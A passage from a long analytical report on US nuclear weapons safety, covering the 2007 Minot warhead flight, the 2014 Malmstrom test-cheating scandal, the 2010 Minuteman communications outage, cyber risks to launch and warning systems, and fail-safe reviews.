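|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Verify every payload before any other work begins | Did not check properly |
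| Scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before letting it move | Gave permission without verifying |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any discrepancy | Noticed that the pylon's number was wrong and told no supervisor |
| Convoy crew, which tows the pylon | Verify the payload | Did not |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Did not |
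| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked each missile, and log it | Did neither |
| Convoy crew at Barksdale | Verify the payload | Checked, and found the warheads |

Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's first investigation, told the senators that about 10 people had broken five procedures and that another 10 to 15 had been involved in three scheduling errors.

Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell assured the committee that the weapons were never in an unsafe condition and were always in the hands of American airmen. When Levin asked, Darnell admitted that the pilots had not known what they were carrying. He also admitted that Minot had not provided the extra guards required when an aircraft on the flight line carries nuclear weapons.

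The risk of an accident was probably small, because nobody had armed the warheads or powered up the pylon. Larry Welch, a retired general who led the Defense Science Board's study, said that a dropped warhead could scatter plutonium only if its high explosive detonated, and he could not imagine how that would happen. The risk of theft was more serious, because a thief could have had more than a day before anyone began looking for the warheads.

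### How the checks wore away

The breakout crew's first check should take about 45 minutes, and no other work is supposed to start until it is finished. Crews at Minot had got into the habit of working in parallel to save time. On this occasion they were hooking the trailer to the tow vehicle during the check.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that Minot had once used orange cones and several placards to distinguish unarmed missiles from armed ones, but by 2007 relied on a single sheet of letter-sized paper. The Defense Science Board found no written order specifying what the markings should be.

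The Air Force once required each group that took over a bomber weapon to check its serial number and sign a formal document. It had dropped that requirement for bombers, on the grounds that their weapons moved only within the base, but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles, which travel on public roads to the silos. Bomber crews still had to "verify" the payload under the remaining checklists, but some did not think this required them to look at it.

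Inspectors missed all of this. Welch told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Some readiness inspections required a base to prepare only one aircraft. Units could know the date of a nuclear surety inspection up to 18 months ahead, which let commanders choose their best people and equipment for it. Minot had usually received favorable reports.

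Darnell blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline "among a small group of airmen" at the two bases. Senator John Warner pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the investigators' other finding, that adherence to procedures had long been declining. The board's evidence favors the second explanation. Its members questioned crews who had played no part in the flight and found similar confusion about what the rules required. They traced the decline to the end of the Cold War, when the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command and the nuclear mission lost people, money and senior attention.

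### Does adding checkers help?

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who thought the always/never dilemma insoluble, has argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he applied the argument to proposals after September 11, 2001, for more guards at nuclear facilities. Engineers can add a spare valve and expect it to work independently of the first, but guards know about each other, which creates three problems:

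- In "social shirking", each person does less because others are there to do the job.
- In "common-mode error", Sagan's term for a common-cause failure, each new guard brings another chance of hiring someone who will help thieves past the rest.
- In "overcompensation", an organization that feels safer takes more risks.

Some invented numbers show how much shirking it takes to do harm. Suppose a single careful checker misses a live warhead once in 100 times. Four equally careful checkers who work independently would all miss it once in 100 million times. If each skips the check half the time because he trusts the other three, all four miss it

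1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 time in 16,

which is about six times worse than the one careful checker. The four remain better than the one as long as each misses fewer than about 32 percent of live warheads, since 0.32 multiplied by itself four times is about 1 in 100. Shirking alone therefore has to be severe before extra people make things worse.

A common-mode error can do harm sooner. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, and one corrupt guard is enough to defeat the rest, then ten guards are almost ten times as likely as one to fail this way. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, while shirking mainly wasted effort and worsened the effect of those errors. The simulation did not show that overcompensation makes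 a system backfire.

Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) accepted Sagan's point and extended it to almost any system in which managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. The main opponents are researchers who study "high reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with few accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of their view that organizations, "properly designed and managed", can compensate for human frailties and be more rational than the individuals in them. On this view, managers should respond to lazy checkers with better training and management rather than by reducing their number.

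Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) think the two schools have talked past each other, partly because both confuse reliability with safety. The difference mattered at Minot, where the ground crews reliably followed work documents that listed a particular pylon for delivery to the aircraft. The documents were wrong, so reliable work produced a dangerous result.

The flight is better evidence of a common-mode error than of shirking. All the crews expected the missiles to be harmless, and the Defense Science Board suggested that this belief might explain why they broke the rules. Some crews may also have relied on the next crew to check, but that is harder to establish.

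The Barksdale crew's actions support the case for extra checks. Its members had the same reason to expect harmless missiles, and four groups had supposedly checked already. They looked anyway because the checklist required it, whatever they believed was inside. An extra check works against a shared mistake only if people carry it out when it seems pointless. The Air Force had once enforced this for bomber weapons with serial numbers and signatures, since a person who signs for a particular warhead cannot easily leave the check to somebody else. It had abandoned the practice, and the board recommended bringing it back.

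### Tighter inspections

After the flight, the Air Force verified every nuclear weapon in its custody, inspected all its nuclear units and temporarily removed 90 people from nuclear duties. It dismissed seven leaders, including Minot's wing commander. Welch warned the senators that the corrections might not last. His task force had reported lesser deficiencies since 1992, and each time the corrections had lapsed as attention faded.

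In March 2008, officials discovered that the Air Force had mistakenly shipped parts of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to Taiwan about 18 months earlier. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff that June. He asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead a Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management. The task force described a "serious erosion of focus, expertise, mission readiness, resources, and discipline". In 2009 the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new organization, Global Strike Command.

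The Air Force also made inspections much stricter and published the results. Within three years, the Defense Science Board thought this had gone too far. Its *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) found progress but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*.

### The missile force in 2013

The missile units stayed more focused on nuclear work than the bomber units after the Cold War, but they also had problems, which *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer, lists. In July 2008, three crew members fell asleep while in possession of launch codes. In April 2013, the missile base at Minot failed a safety inspection, and that spring the Air Force took a group of launch officers there off duty.

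In October 2013 the public learned that the missile force had reprimanded four officers over open blast doors, heavy doors that protect a launch control center from explosions and intruders. Fujii-Takamoto writes that the officers were waiting for the next crew to relieve them. A crew member was also asleep, which the 1996 rules forbade while a blast door was open.

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed its nuclear surety inspection in August 2013. Part of the reason became public the following year, when the Associated Press obtained an internal review of an exercise. Attackers in the exercise captured a missile silo and the security team could not retake it quickly, which the reviewers called a "critical deficiency", according to the Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014). The Air Force responded with more training.

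Two senior commanders also lost their posts that autumn. Major General Michael Carey, who led all the land-based missiles as head of 20th Air Force, had behaved rudely and appeared drunk for much of an official trip to Russia. Another commander's offense was passing counterfeit gambling chips (MacDonald, 2014, *U.S. ICBM Force*). After Carey's removal, the Air Force began screening candidates for senior nuclear posts with interviews, a medical review and an internet search.

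### Test answers on telephones

Each month a missile launch officer took three written tests on missile operations, each with about 30 questions. The passing score was 90 percent.

In 2013, Air Force criminal investigators looking into synthetic drug use found test material on the phones of three launch officers at Malmstrom who were among their suspects. The Air Force announced the cheating in January 2014. Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of Strategic Command, ordered the entire missile force to retest by the end of the following day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

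Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, gave the results on March 27. According to the U.S. Air Force's transcript, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), he said four officers had been at the center of a ring that shared answers by text message and photograph, including one photograph of a classified answer. The cheating lasted from at least November 2011 until November 2013.

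### How many officers cheated

Published counts of those involved range from 79 to 100. The numbers fit together once it is clear what each one covers.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 92 | Crew members under investigation in January 2014 |
| 98 | Officers the criminal investigators had implicated by the time they handed over their cases |
| 88 | Cases they gave to Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, who led the command's own inquiry; they kept the other 10 |
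| 79 | Cases that Holmes substantiated, leaving nine that he could not |
| 89 | Fujii-Takamoto's total, apparently the 79 plus the 10 that the criminal investigators kept |
| 100 | Officers under investigation by March 27 |

Work on individual cases continued after Holmes finished his report. By the March briefing, commanders were handling 91 of the 100 cases and criminal investigators the other nine, most of which involved classified information. Holmes could not substantiate nine of the 100 cases, which left 91 officers, so the true number of offenders was at least 79 and, on these figures, no more than 91.

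Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 people implicated in the cheating. Twenty-eight had sent and received answers, 30 had received them, nine had asked for and received them, four had only sent them, and three had asked without success. The other five had known about the cheating and not reported it. A total of 67 had received answers.

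Wilson emphasized that 99.5 percent of the roughly 25,000 people in Global Strike Command did their jobs with excellence, but most of them did not launch missiles. Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, so the 100 under investigation were about half of them. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) also reported that share. Fujii-Takamoto's 89 were about a fifth of all the Air Force's missile crew members.

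Most of the offenders received administrative reprimands or similar action. By February 2015, 16 had received the more serious nonjudicial punishment, which cost them pay, and four cases were pending. The Air Force also removed nine leaders at Malmstrom: the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, four squadron commanders, two directors of operations, and the officer in charge of standards and evaluation. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating.

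Reporters at the briefing doubted that only one base had the problem. Wilson replied that investigators had followed the evidence and it had not led them to other bases. They had questioned commanders and focus groups at those bases, and the command had asked every crew member to report any compromised test material, but nobody reported any. People who have cheated have good reason not to admit it, however, and investigators found the cheating at Malmstrom through the phones of officers suspected of drug offenses. According to Fujii-Takamoto, some instructors at the missile school in California had led students to expect help with tests at their future bases. This makes Malmstrom's officers look less unusual, though it does not prove that others cheated.

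### Why perfect scores mattered

None of the officers needed the answers to pass. Holmes concluded that they cheated to get perfect scores, because commanders treated anything less as a failure. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said that in some cases test scores alone had decided who got promoted.

Commanders had little way to distinguish between missile officers who did everything right on quiet underground shifts, so they compared test scores. Good scores also led to instructor jobs and then office jobs, which took the best officers away from the missiles. Everyone else learned that an error could end a career, and investigators found that crews considered it counterproductive to identify their own mistakes.

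The standard was close to impossible to meet honestly. Suppose a very good officer has a 99 percent chance of getting any one question right. That officer will score at least 27 out of 30, and so pass, in all but about one test in 4,500. But the chance of a perfect score on all 90 questions in a month is

0.99 multiplied by itself 90 times = about 40 percent,

and the chance of a perfect year is about 1 in 50,000. An officer with an unbroken record of perfect scores was therefore much more likely to have had help than to be that good. Commanders who relied on the scores could no longer tell who was competent.

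Leaders also sent mixed signals about what counted as cheating. According to the investigators' report, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter, they pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that helped struggling crew members. Missile crews work in pairs and learn to rely on each other, but they took the tests alone. Senior officers took the tests together to check whether the questions were fair, which some crews regarded as cheating.

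At the briefing, one reporter suggested that blaming the culture gave the officers an excuse, and James answered that it would have taken only one person to speak up. Wilson put more weight on the four ringleaders and said the cheating would probably never have happened without them. The ringleaders may explain how the answers spread, but not why so many officers accepted them for two years. The Air Force also removed the commanders for not knowing what their crews were doing while criticizing commanders for micromanaging. Wilson addressed this tension by saying that a commander should know what goes on in the squadron without making every decision for it.

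Fujii-Takamoto thinks the investigators blamed the missile force's leaders too much. He traces the problem to decades of Air Force decisions about money, careers and organization. Lowther, who served on the investigating team, gives a similar account in *A year later* (2015). Crews drove up to three hours to work in vehicles with over 200,000 miles on them, and cuts had left squadrons without the mid-level officers who used to guide lieutenants. He adds that the stricter inspections after 2007 put pressure on units already short of people. Many current and former officers told him that this pressure had helped motivate the cheating.

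That explanation makes the cheating partly a side effect of the response to the Minot flight. Inspections before 2007 were too easy to reveal bad habits, and later ones were so threatening that people hid their mistakes. A reader named Richard Brown, who said he was a launch officer from 1973 to 1977, commented below Lowther's article that his generation had called the system "Management By Fear". If he is right, the fear predates the neglect that followed the Cold War, and more money alone would not remove it.

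### The reviews and reforms of 2014

Five reports on the missile force appeared within months, with almost 1,000 pages between them.

- Holmes's inquiry covered the cheating and its causes, and made about 40 recommendations.
- A small team of officers studied training and evaluation.
- The Force Improvement Program asked airmen themselves what needed fixing. Junior members interviewed 835 of their peers, and the program made more than 300 recommendations.
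- Madelyn Creedon, a Pentagon official, and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led an internal review of all American nuclear forces for Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, who had also learned of cheating in the Navy's nuclear program.
- Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, led an external review.

The reports agreed closely, and Lowther notes that many of their recommendations had appeared in earlier studies. Welch had been warning about the same decline for years.

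The Air Force first made the monthly tests pass or fail, and then replaced them with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being disqualified from duty. It moved instructors back into the missile squadrons. Officers would spend three years on alert and then three as instructors or evaluators, so that instructors would have more experience in the job. Each squadron got two more mid-level officers to fill the gap between lieutenants and their commander.

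The Air Force also set aside $19 million in 2014 for repairs and other improvements, according to Lyle in *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*. Lowther reports that it had moved a total of $160 million to the missile force by early 2015. The missile force bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks, and crews began cleaning launch centers that nobody had scrubbed thoroughly since they were built. Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more positions, over 700 of them in 20th Air Force.

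Lowther reported that the Air Force had carried out, or begun to carry out, 98 percent of the Force Improvement Program's recommendations. He returned to the three missile bases after a year and found a stark contrast with his first visit. This is useful evidence, but he had helped to write one of the reports, and the 98 percent figure does not measure how people behave. Some of the experienced officers he interviewed worried that a later commander would move the money elsewhere. He thought the test would be whether the Air Force stayed committed over the next 5, 10 and 15 years.

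Mistakes continued while the reviews were under way. On May 16, 2014, a maintenance team at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming was troubleshooting a Minuteman III that had stopped working. The team chief, who was properly trained, took a step his instructions did not call for and caused about $1.8 million in damage to the missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation* states that the three team members were decertified, retrained and returned to duty.

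### Nearly 1,500 smaller incidents

Only a small share of incidents were publicized. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reports from 2009 to 2013 of "Dull Swords", the Air Force's term for lower-level incidents involving nuclear weapons. The reports covered mechanical failures of weapons and handling equipment, security lapses, and safety rule violations, some of them intentional.

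This is almost 300 reports a year, or about six a week. The total alone does not show that the force was unsafe. It combines equipment failures with rule violations, and without figures for other periods it cannot show whether things were getting worse. A high number can be a good sign, since a unit that reports small faults can fix them before they become large ones. But the investigators at Malmstrom found that crews were afraid to admit mistakes. If the same fear affected other units, the list is incomplete, and the missing incidents are most likely errors that people could hide.

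### What locks cannot do

The safeguards against an unauthorized launch held in all of these cases, and nobody bypassed a lock. The 2007 warheads stayed unarmed, and a Malmstrom crew that had cheated on every test would still have needed the enable code.

Discipline decayed among the people responsible for custody. At Minot, the deputy maintenance chief recognized that the pylon was wrong but did not report it, and at Malmstrom, dozens of officers knew that their colleagues were cheating and did not report them. The Air Force can test whether the second member of a two-person team knows the procedure, but it has no comparable test of whether he will challenge a friend or delay a job.

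Locks also depend on guards, who must notice a theft and recover the weapon while the lock delays the thief. In 2007 nobody noticed for a day and a half that nuclear weapons were missing. In the 2013 exercise the guards failed to retake a silo in time, even though they knew which one the attackers held.

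## Cyber weaknesses in launch links and authentication

An intruder can attack the links between a headquarters and its missiles without getting past guards or holding a key. The links carry orders to the crews and bring back reports on the missiles, and the crews have few other ways to find out what is happening.

### Four ways to interfere

Andrew Futter, a British political scientist who has written a book on hacking and nuclear weapons, separates attacks that disable the weapons, which threaten positive control, from attacks that enable somebody to use them, which threaten negative control. Some intrusions would threaten both.

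| What the intruder does | Likely effect | Control at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a false launch order | Crews fire although the president has decided nothing | Negative |
| Blocks a genuine order | Crews receive it too late or not at all | Positive |
| Falsifies status readings | Crews overlook an attempted launch, or write off missiles that work | Both |
| Steals code material | The intruder can read or forge messages until the military replaces the codes | Negative, then positive during the replacement |

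A false order is the hardest attack to carry out, because a forger would need stolen codes, probably from an insider. In the best-known American case, which involved no hacking, US Navy sailor John Walker compromised Navy codes from 1967 to 1985 with the help of his brother, son and a friend. Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* quotes research on one of the compromised systems, which carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. The research found that far too many people had access to the keys and that the system's design made it "effectively impossible to detect or prevent rogue insiders". Reading that traffic would not have been enough to forge a launch order, which also had to match the sealed codes on board, but the case shows that one trusted person can defeat encryption that no outsider could break.

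### A transmitter in Maine

In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found that outsiders could have taken control of an important Navy radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Blair described the discovery in a New York Times article, also published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017). His account relies on interviews with unnamed military officials, and he did not claim that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

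An intruder who controlled the transmitter could have shut it down, which would have threatened positive control. The Navy's relay aircraft, if working, would have limited the damage. Sending a false order would have been more dangerous but would also have required valid codes. Blair did not say whether the codes were exposed too.

The Navy was alarmed enough to redesign its procedures so that submarine crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if they could verify it through a second source. This explains why, as Blair described elsewhere, crews would surface to confirm such an order. A commission had already recommended in 1992 the safe that the Navy installed on its submarines in 1997, so the safe was not a response to this discovery.

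Confirming a message through a second transmitter works because an intruder who controls one probably does not control the other. The American wire services adopted the same remedy after the false alert of 1971. But confirming a message takes a submarine time and can reveal its position.

The rule covers only unexpected orders, so a forged order would be more likely to succeed in a crisis, when the Navy has already raised its alert level and crews half expect an order. But if the Navy required a second source in wartime too, an enemy could prevent retaliation by cutting the second channel. The Navy apparently chose to give priority to preventing unauthorized launches in peacetime and to ensuring that crews can carry out valid orders in war.

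### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, the launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American force. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, reported that the interruption lasted nearly 45 minutes, but later accounts usually put it at nearly an hour.

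The launch centers take turns communicating with the silos. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, said one center had apparently sent signals in the wrong time slot. The crews isolated the problem and restored the system. Security teams with cameras spent several hours visiting all 50 silos and found no sign of sabotage.

The investigators finished their report on November 15. According to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, they found that a replacement circuit card was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot, which effectively jammed communications between the missiles and all five launch centers. The same fault had occurred in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the resulting recommendations. These included laying a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, which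 the investigators thought might have prevented the outage. Pessin (2010), in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, reported that the same type of part had failed at two other launch centers in the late 1990s.

The circuit card was a single point of failure for the cable links, even though the squadron had five launch control centers. Wiese quotes an Air Force evaluator who claimed that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system".

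### What the critics asked

Associated Press (2010) reported the Air Force's claim that the United States had not lost the ability to launch the missiles, while Blair wrote that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders. Both statements can be true, because officers in an aircraft could have sent the launch commands by radio. But the force had lost its normal route for an order and depended on this backup. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the outage "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 300 alerts he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times.

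Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quotes a report by the journalist Marc Ambinder that the silos' alarms for intruders and for the removal of a warhead were offline. A spokesperson said that the base could still monitor the missiles' security. The Air Force decided to send people to look at every silo, which suggests that it did not want to rely on remote monitoring alone. The Air Force said that early reports blaming the outage on a power failure were wrong.

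The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* recounts Blair's objection that the launch centers had "lost their ability to detect and cancel any unauthorized launch attempts", which he thought should have worried the public more. The crews could not get an inhibit command to the silos. Blair later added that, for all the crews knew, somebody had started the countdown on all 50 missiles.

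This was a real loss of negative control, but a launch was still unlikely. The jam that stopped the crews from inhibiting a vote would also have obstructed a false vote sent over the same cables. An intruder would have needed another way in, most plausibly the radio channel, as well as the code that enables the missiles. If the silos' hold-off timers expired during the outage and the silos began accepting commands from aircraft, the codes were the main remaining barrier against a false radio command, since no ground crew could have inhibited it.

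The Air Force also took far longer to rule out an attack than a crisis would have allowed. Inspecting the silos took hours, the Air Force was still analyzing the cause four days later, and the investigators' report came 23 days after the outage. If crews had lost 50 missiles from their screens during a confrontation with Russia, they would have had minutes to decide whether to suspect a loose circuit card or an attack.

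### Protection through antiquity

The Air Force's best-known reply to fears of hacking is that the Minuteman system is too old to hack. A code officer quoted by Wiese said that most modern computers cannot connect to it, a defense his colleagues call "protection through antiquity." The evaluator added that in most situations the launch centers and silos have no contact with outside computer systems, so "nobody could hack in."

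Age and isolation protect equipment in different ways. Age helps because few people know the equipment and ordinary malicious software will not run on it. Isolation helps because outsiders have no route to it. Old equipment without isolation would be poorly protected against a state with the resources to study it, while a new computer with no outside connection might be quite safe.

Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks dating from the 1970s in a system that relays emergency action messages. It then replaced them with solid-state storage, which removed some of the protection that came from the system's age but did not in itself connect the system to anything. Engineers make a larger change when they replace dedicated cables and purpose-built equipment with networked links and commercial parts.

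Some evidence suggests that even the old equipment was not fully isolated. After the 2010 outage, President Barack Obama ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. Officials told Blair that the investigators found internet connections to the Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. If this is right, the evaluator's qualification "in most situations" matters a great deal, because the silos were not always isolated. The weakness threatened only positive control, since a missile without guidance cannot be launched.

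Isolation also does not protect against faults or malicious code already inside a part when technicians install it. Blair wrote that the military buys much of its hardware and software from commercial suppliers and lacks adequate control over the supply chain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in weapon systems under development. It did not name the systems, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about new nuclear equipment but does not prove that any particular system is weak.

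In 2013 the Defense Science Board warned more broadly that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. It wanted Strategic Command to make sure that the nuclear forces would still work under such an attack. Congress has since required a classified assessment every year. According to Breaking Defense, one assessment worried legislators enough that they demanded details of how the military would monitor and defend its nuclear command systems.

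Britain had the same argument over its Trident submarines. Des Browne, a former defense secretary, warned that without a full check of its systems the country had no guarantee of a reliable deterrent. New Statesman replied that Trident is "air-gapped", meaning that its network is not connected to the public internet. But it is connected to the main Ministry of Defence network, so its isolation depends on how well the ministry protects the main network. A submarine is harder to reach on patrol than in port, where technicians load software and replace parts.

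The United States will have to operate old and new equipment side by side for a long time. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* describes an April 2026 Senate hearing on replacing the whole arsenal. The Sentinel missile, which will bring new software and cabling, was supposed to start replacing Minuteman in 2029, but the Air Force now expects the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s. Sentinel's estimated cost has risen from $78 billion to over $141 billion. The GAO reported in February that the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman through 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

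The delay extends the protection that old equipment provides, but it also prolongs the problems of aging parts. If worn connectors make cards harder to seat, aging may have caused the 1998 and 2010 outages. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is also bringing artificial intelligence into the cyber defense of its nuclear communications, although they describe nuclear uses of the technology as a low priority for now.

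### Genuine codes and a false warning

The most common reply to fears of a hacked launch is that encryption and isolation keep outsiders from launching anything. This is convincing for an outsider with no codes and no accomplice. Wiese's code officer credited the National Security Agency with "virtually uncrackable" encryption. Blair (2003) wrote that American and Russian missiles were "waiting for a couple of computer signals to fire", and he later added that the missiles would respond to the signals no matter who sent them. That is accurate but incomplete, because the signals have to include a valid enable code.

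It is much less convincing about the rest of the system. Encryption cannot force a jammed message through, and it cannot help if the president orders a launch because somebody has falsified the warning of an attack. In that case the president's card, the war room's challenge, the sealed authenticators and the enable code would all be genuine, and every crew would be right to turn its keys. Negative control in its usual sense would not have failed, because the weapons would have been used on a proper order.

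Officials have acted on false data produced by accident. On November 9, 1979, a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a working computer at the headquarters that watched for missile attacks on North America, and the screens showed a large Soviet strike. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bombers prepared to take off, and the president's airborne command post left the ground without Jimmy Carter. The alarm ended after six minutes, when satellites had still not confirmed an attack. A faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms in June 1980.

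A loss of communications can mislead commanders as much as false data can. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with its early-warning radar in Greenland and, at the same moment, with the air defense headquarters in Colorado. Its officers thought it unlikely that both links had broken by chance, and ordered the whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. A bomber circling near the radar then reached it by radio and learned that it had not been attacked. One failed telephone switch had cut both links. AT&T had assured the government that it had installed backup circuits, but it had not.

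What stopped these alarms was information from somewhere else, such as the satellites in 1979 and the bomber in 1961. A capable intruder would try to corrupt that as well. Some invented numbers show what this does to the value of a confirmed warning. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and that satellites and radars would both detect it. Suppose also that accidental faults would make both report an attack 1 time in 100,000. If both do report one, the chance that it is real is

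0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00001) = about 99 percent.

Now add a 1 in 500 chance that an intruder has falsified both reports. The chance that the attack is real falls to

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00001 + 0.002) = about 33 percent.

The screens would look the same in both cases. A president who trusted them would be wrong two times in three, and one who had learned to distrust them might ignore a real attack. In 2018 Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that leaders cannot rely on a compromised system to make decisions. A state could therefore damage an opponent's deterrent merely by convincing the opponent that its warning data might be false.

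The short time for a decision makes this worse. Blair estimated that the president would have three to six minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack, and the 1979 false alarm took six minutes to clear up. He proposed taking American and Russian missiles off high alert and abandoning plans to launch them on early indications of an attack. The long-standing objection is that missiles in known silos may not survive an attack if they have to wait. He also wanted the nuclear powers to agree not to intrude on one another's nuclear networks. The objection to this is that spying on an opponent's network and preparing to sabotage it can look alike to those defending it.

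Less drastic measures would help decision-makers check what they are told. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026), a three-month study paid for by the British Ministry of Defence, recommended tools to detect, verify and compare information, protection against disruption of data, and stronger procedural safeguards against accidents. Comparing sources would help only if they are independent, which the telephone circuits in 1961 were not.

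### The fail-safe review

In 1958 the Air Force used the term "fail safe" for its bombers' turn-back procedure. The term now covers any measure that prevents a fault or an intrusion from leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Jeane Kirkpatrick's commission carried out the first American fail-safe review in the early 1990s, before cyberattacks were a major concern. Its recommendations led to the submarine safe.

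Congress ordered a second review in its defense legislation for 2022. The law required an independent committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system and the systems that warn of attack, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The committee was to look for safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The review therefore covered launches in which every code is genuine as well as hacked ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, had campaigned for the review since 2020. Its campaign drew partly on two studies it had published on cyber threats and on the digital parts of the new arsenal, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*.

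The committee finished its work in 2024, but accounts differ on whether Congress received a briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that it did, while Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, assumed that it had not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to be right, because it worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was only assuming. She also noted that the Trump administration had said nothing in public about the review or about carrying out its findings.

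The Pentagon does not plan to update its Nuclear Posture Review, which might have addressed these weaknesses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 version was sufficient. Secrecy about the weaknesses is understandable, since a list of them would help an intruder. But the 1998 recommendations on circuit cards also went unfinished out of public view, and Congress is the only outside body that could find out whether the same is happening now.

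No other nuclear power is known to have completed such a review. In February 2026, a group of former ministers, commanders and diplomats, including a former head of India's nuclear forces and a former chief of Pakistan's army, called on all nuclear powers to strengthen their safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), the group's statement, warned that even non-state groups could now mount cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command and early warning. It stressed that a country can strengthen its safeguards alone, without a treaty or verification.

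France's published defense code describes some of its safeguards, including the separation between the people who carry out nuclear orders and the people responsible for security. France also reports on these safeguards to its parliament. Britain has no equivalent document. Berghofer found only one recent discussion of the subject in the British Parliament, when Browne asked whether the government planned a review like the American one. A Ministry of Defence group monitors the vulnerability of the whole deterrent, from equipment to operations, but the ministry has published very little about the group's work.

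## Launch software and the 2018 Hawaii missile alert

In the mid-1990s the Air Force gave Minuteman crews a console whose computers collected launch orders and changed the missiles' targets. The Air Force still required two officers to check each order and launch by hand. Hawaii's emergency agency had much less protection against a false public warning. It relied on one employee and a confirmation prompt, which failed to prevent a false missile alert in January 2018.

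### One console for two officers

By the 1980s the Air Force had added so much equipment to its launch control centers that crews struggled to keep up. In 1987 Strategic Air Command complained of "the potential for error, particularly in a crisis situation." The remedy was Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting, or REACT. According to Nuclear Companion, REACT cost about $632 million and went into 50 launch centers, mostly between 1994 and 1996. The website's account of the launch steps is reconstructed from unclassified material, and former crew members have corrected parts of it in the comments.

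On the older consoles, messages printed out on three racks, and an officer had to gather the copies. REACT's computer receives messages by radio, satellite and a digital network, discards duplicates, sounds an alarm and shows the message on a screen. The two officers, who used to sit several feet apart, now sit side by side, partly because the Air Force wanted a console that would fit in a rail car for a train-based missile it later canceled.

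REACT also continued a long effort to change targets faster. At first a team had to carry a tape to each silo, which took 16 to 24 hours per missile and 45 days for the whole force. In the 1970s a new computer system cut the time to 25 minutes per missile. Squadrons could work in parallel, but each could change only one missile at a time, so a full change took

50 × 25 minutes = about 21 hours.

Strategic Air Command wanted to go faster still, because more and more Soviet targets could move.

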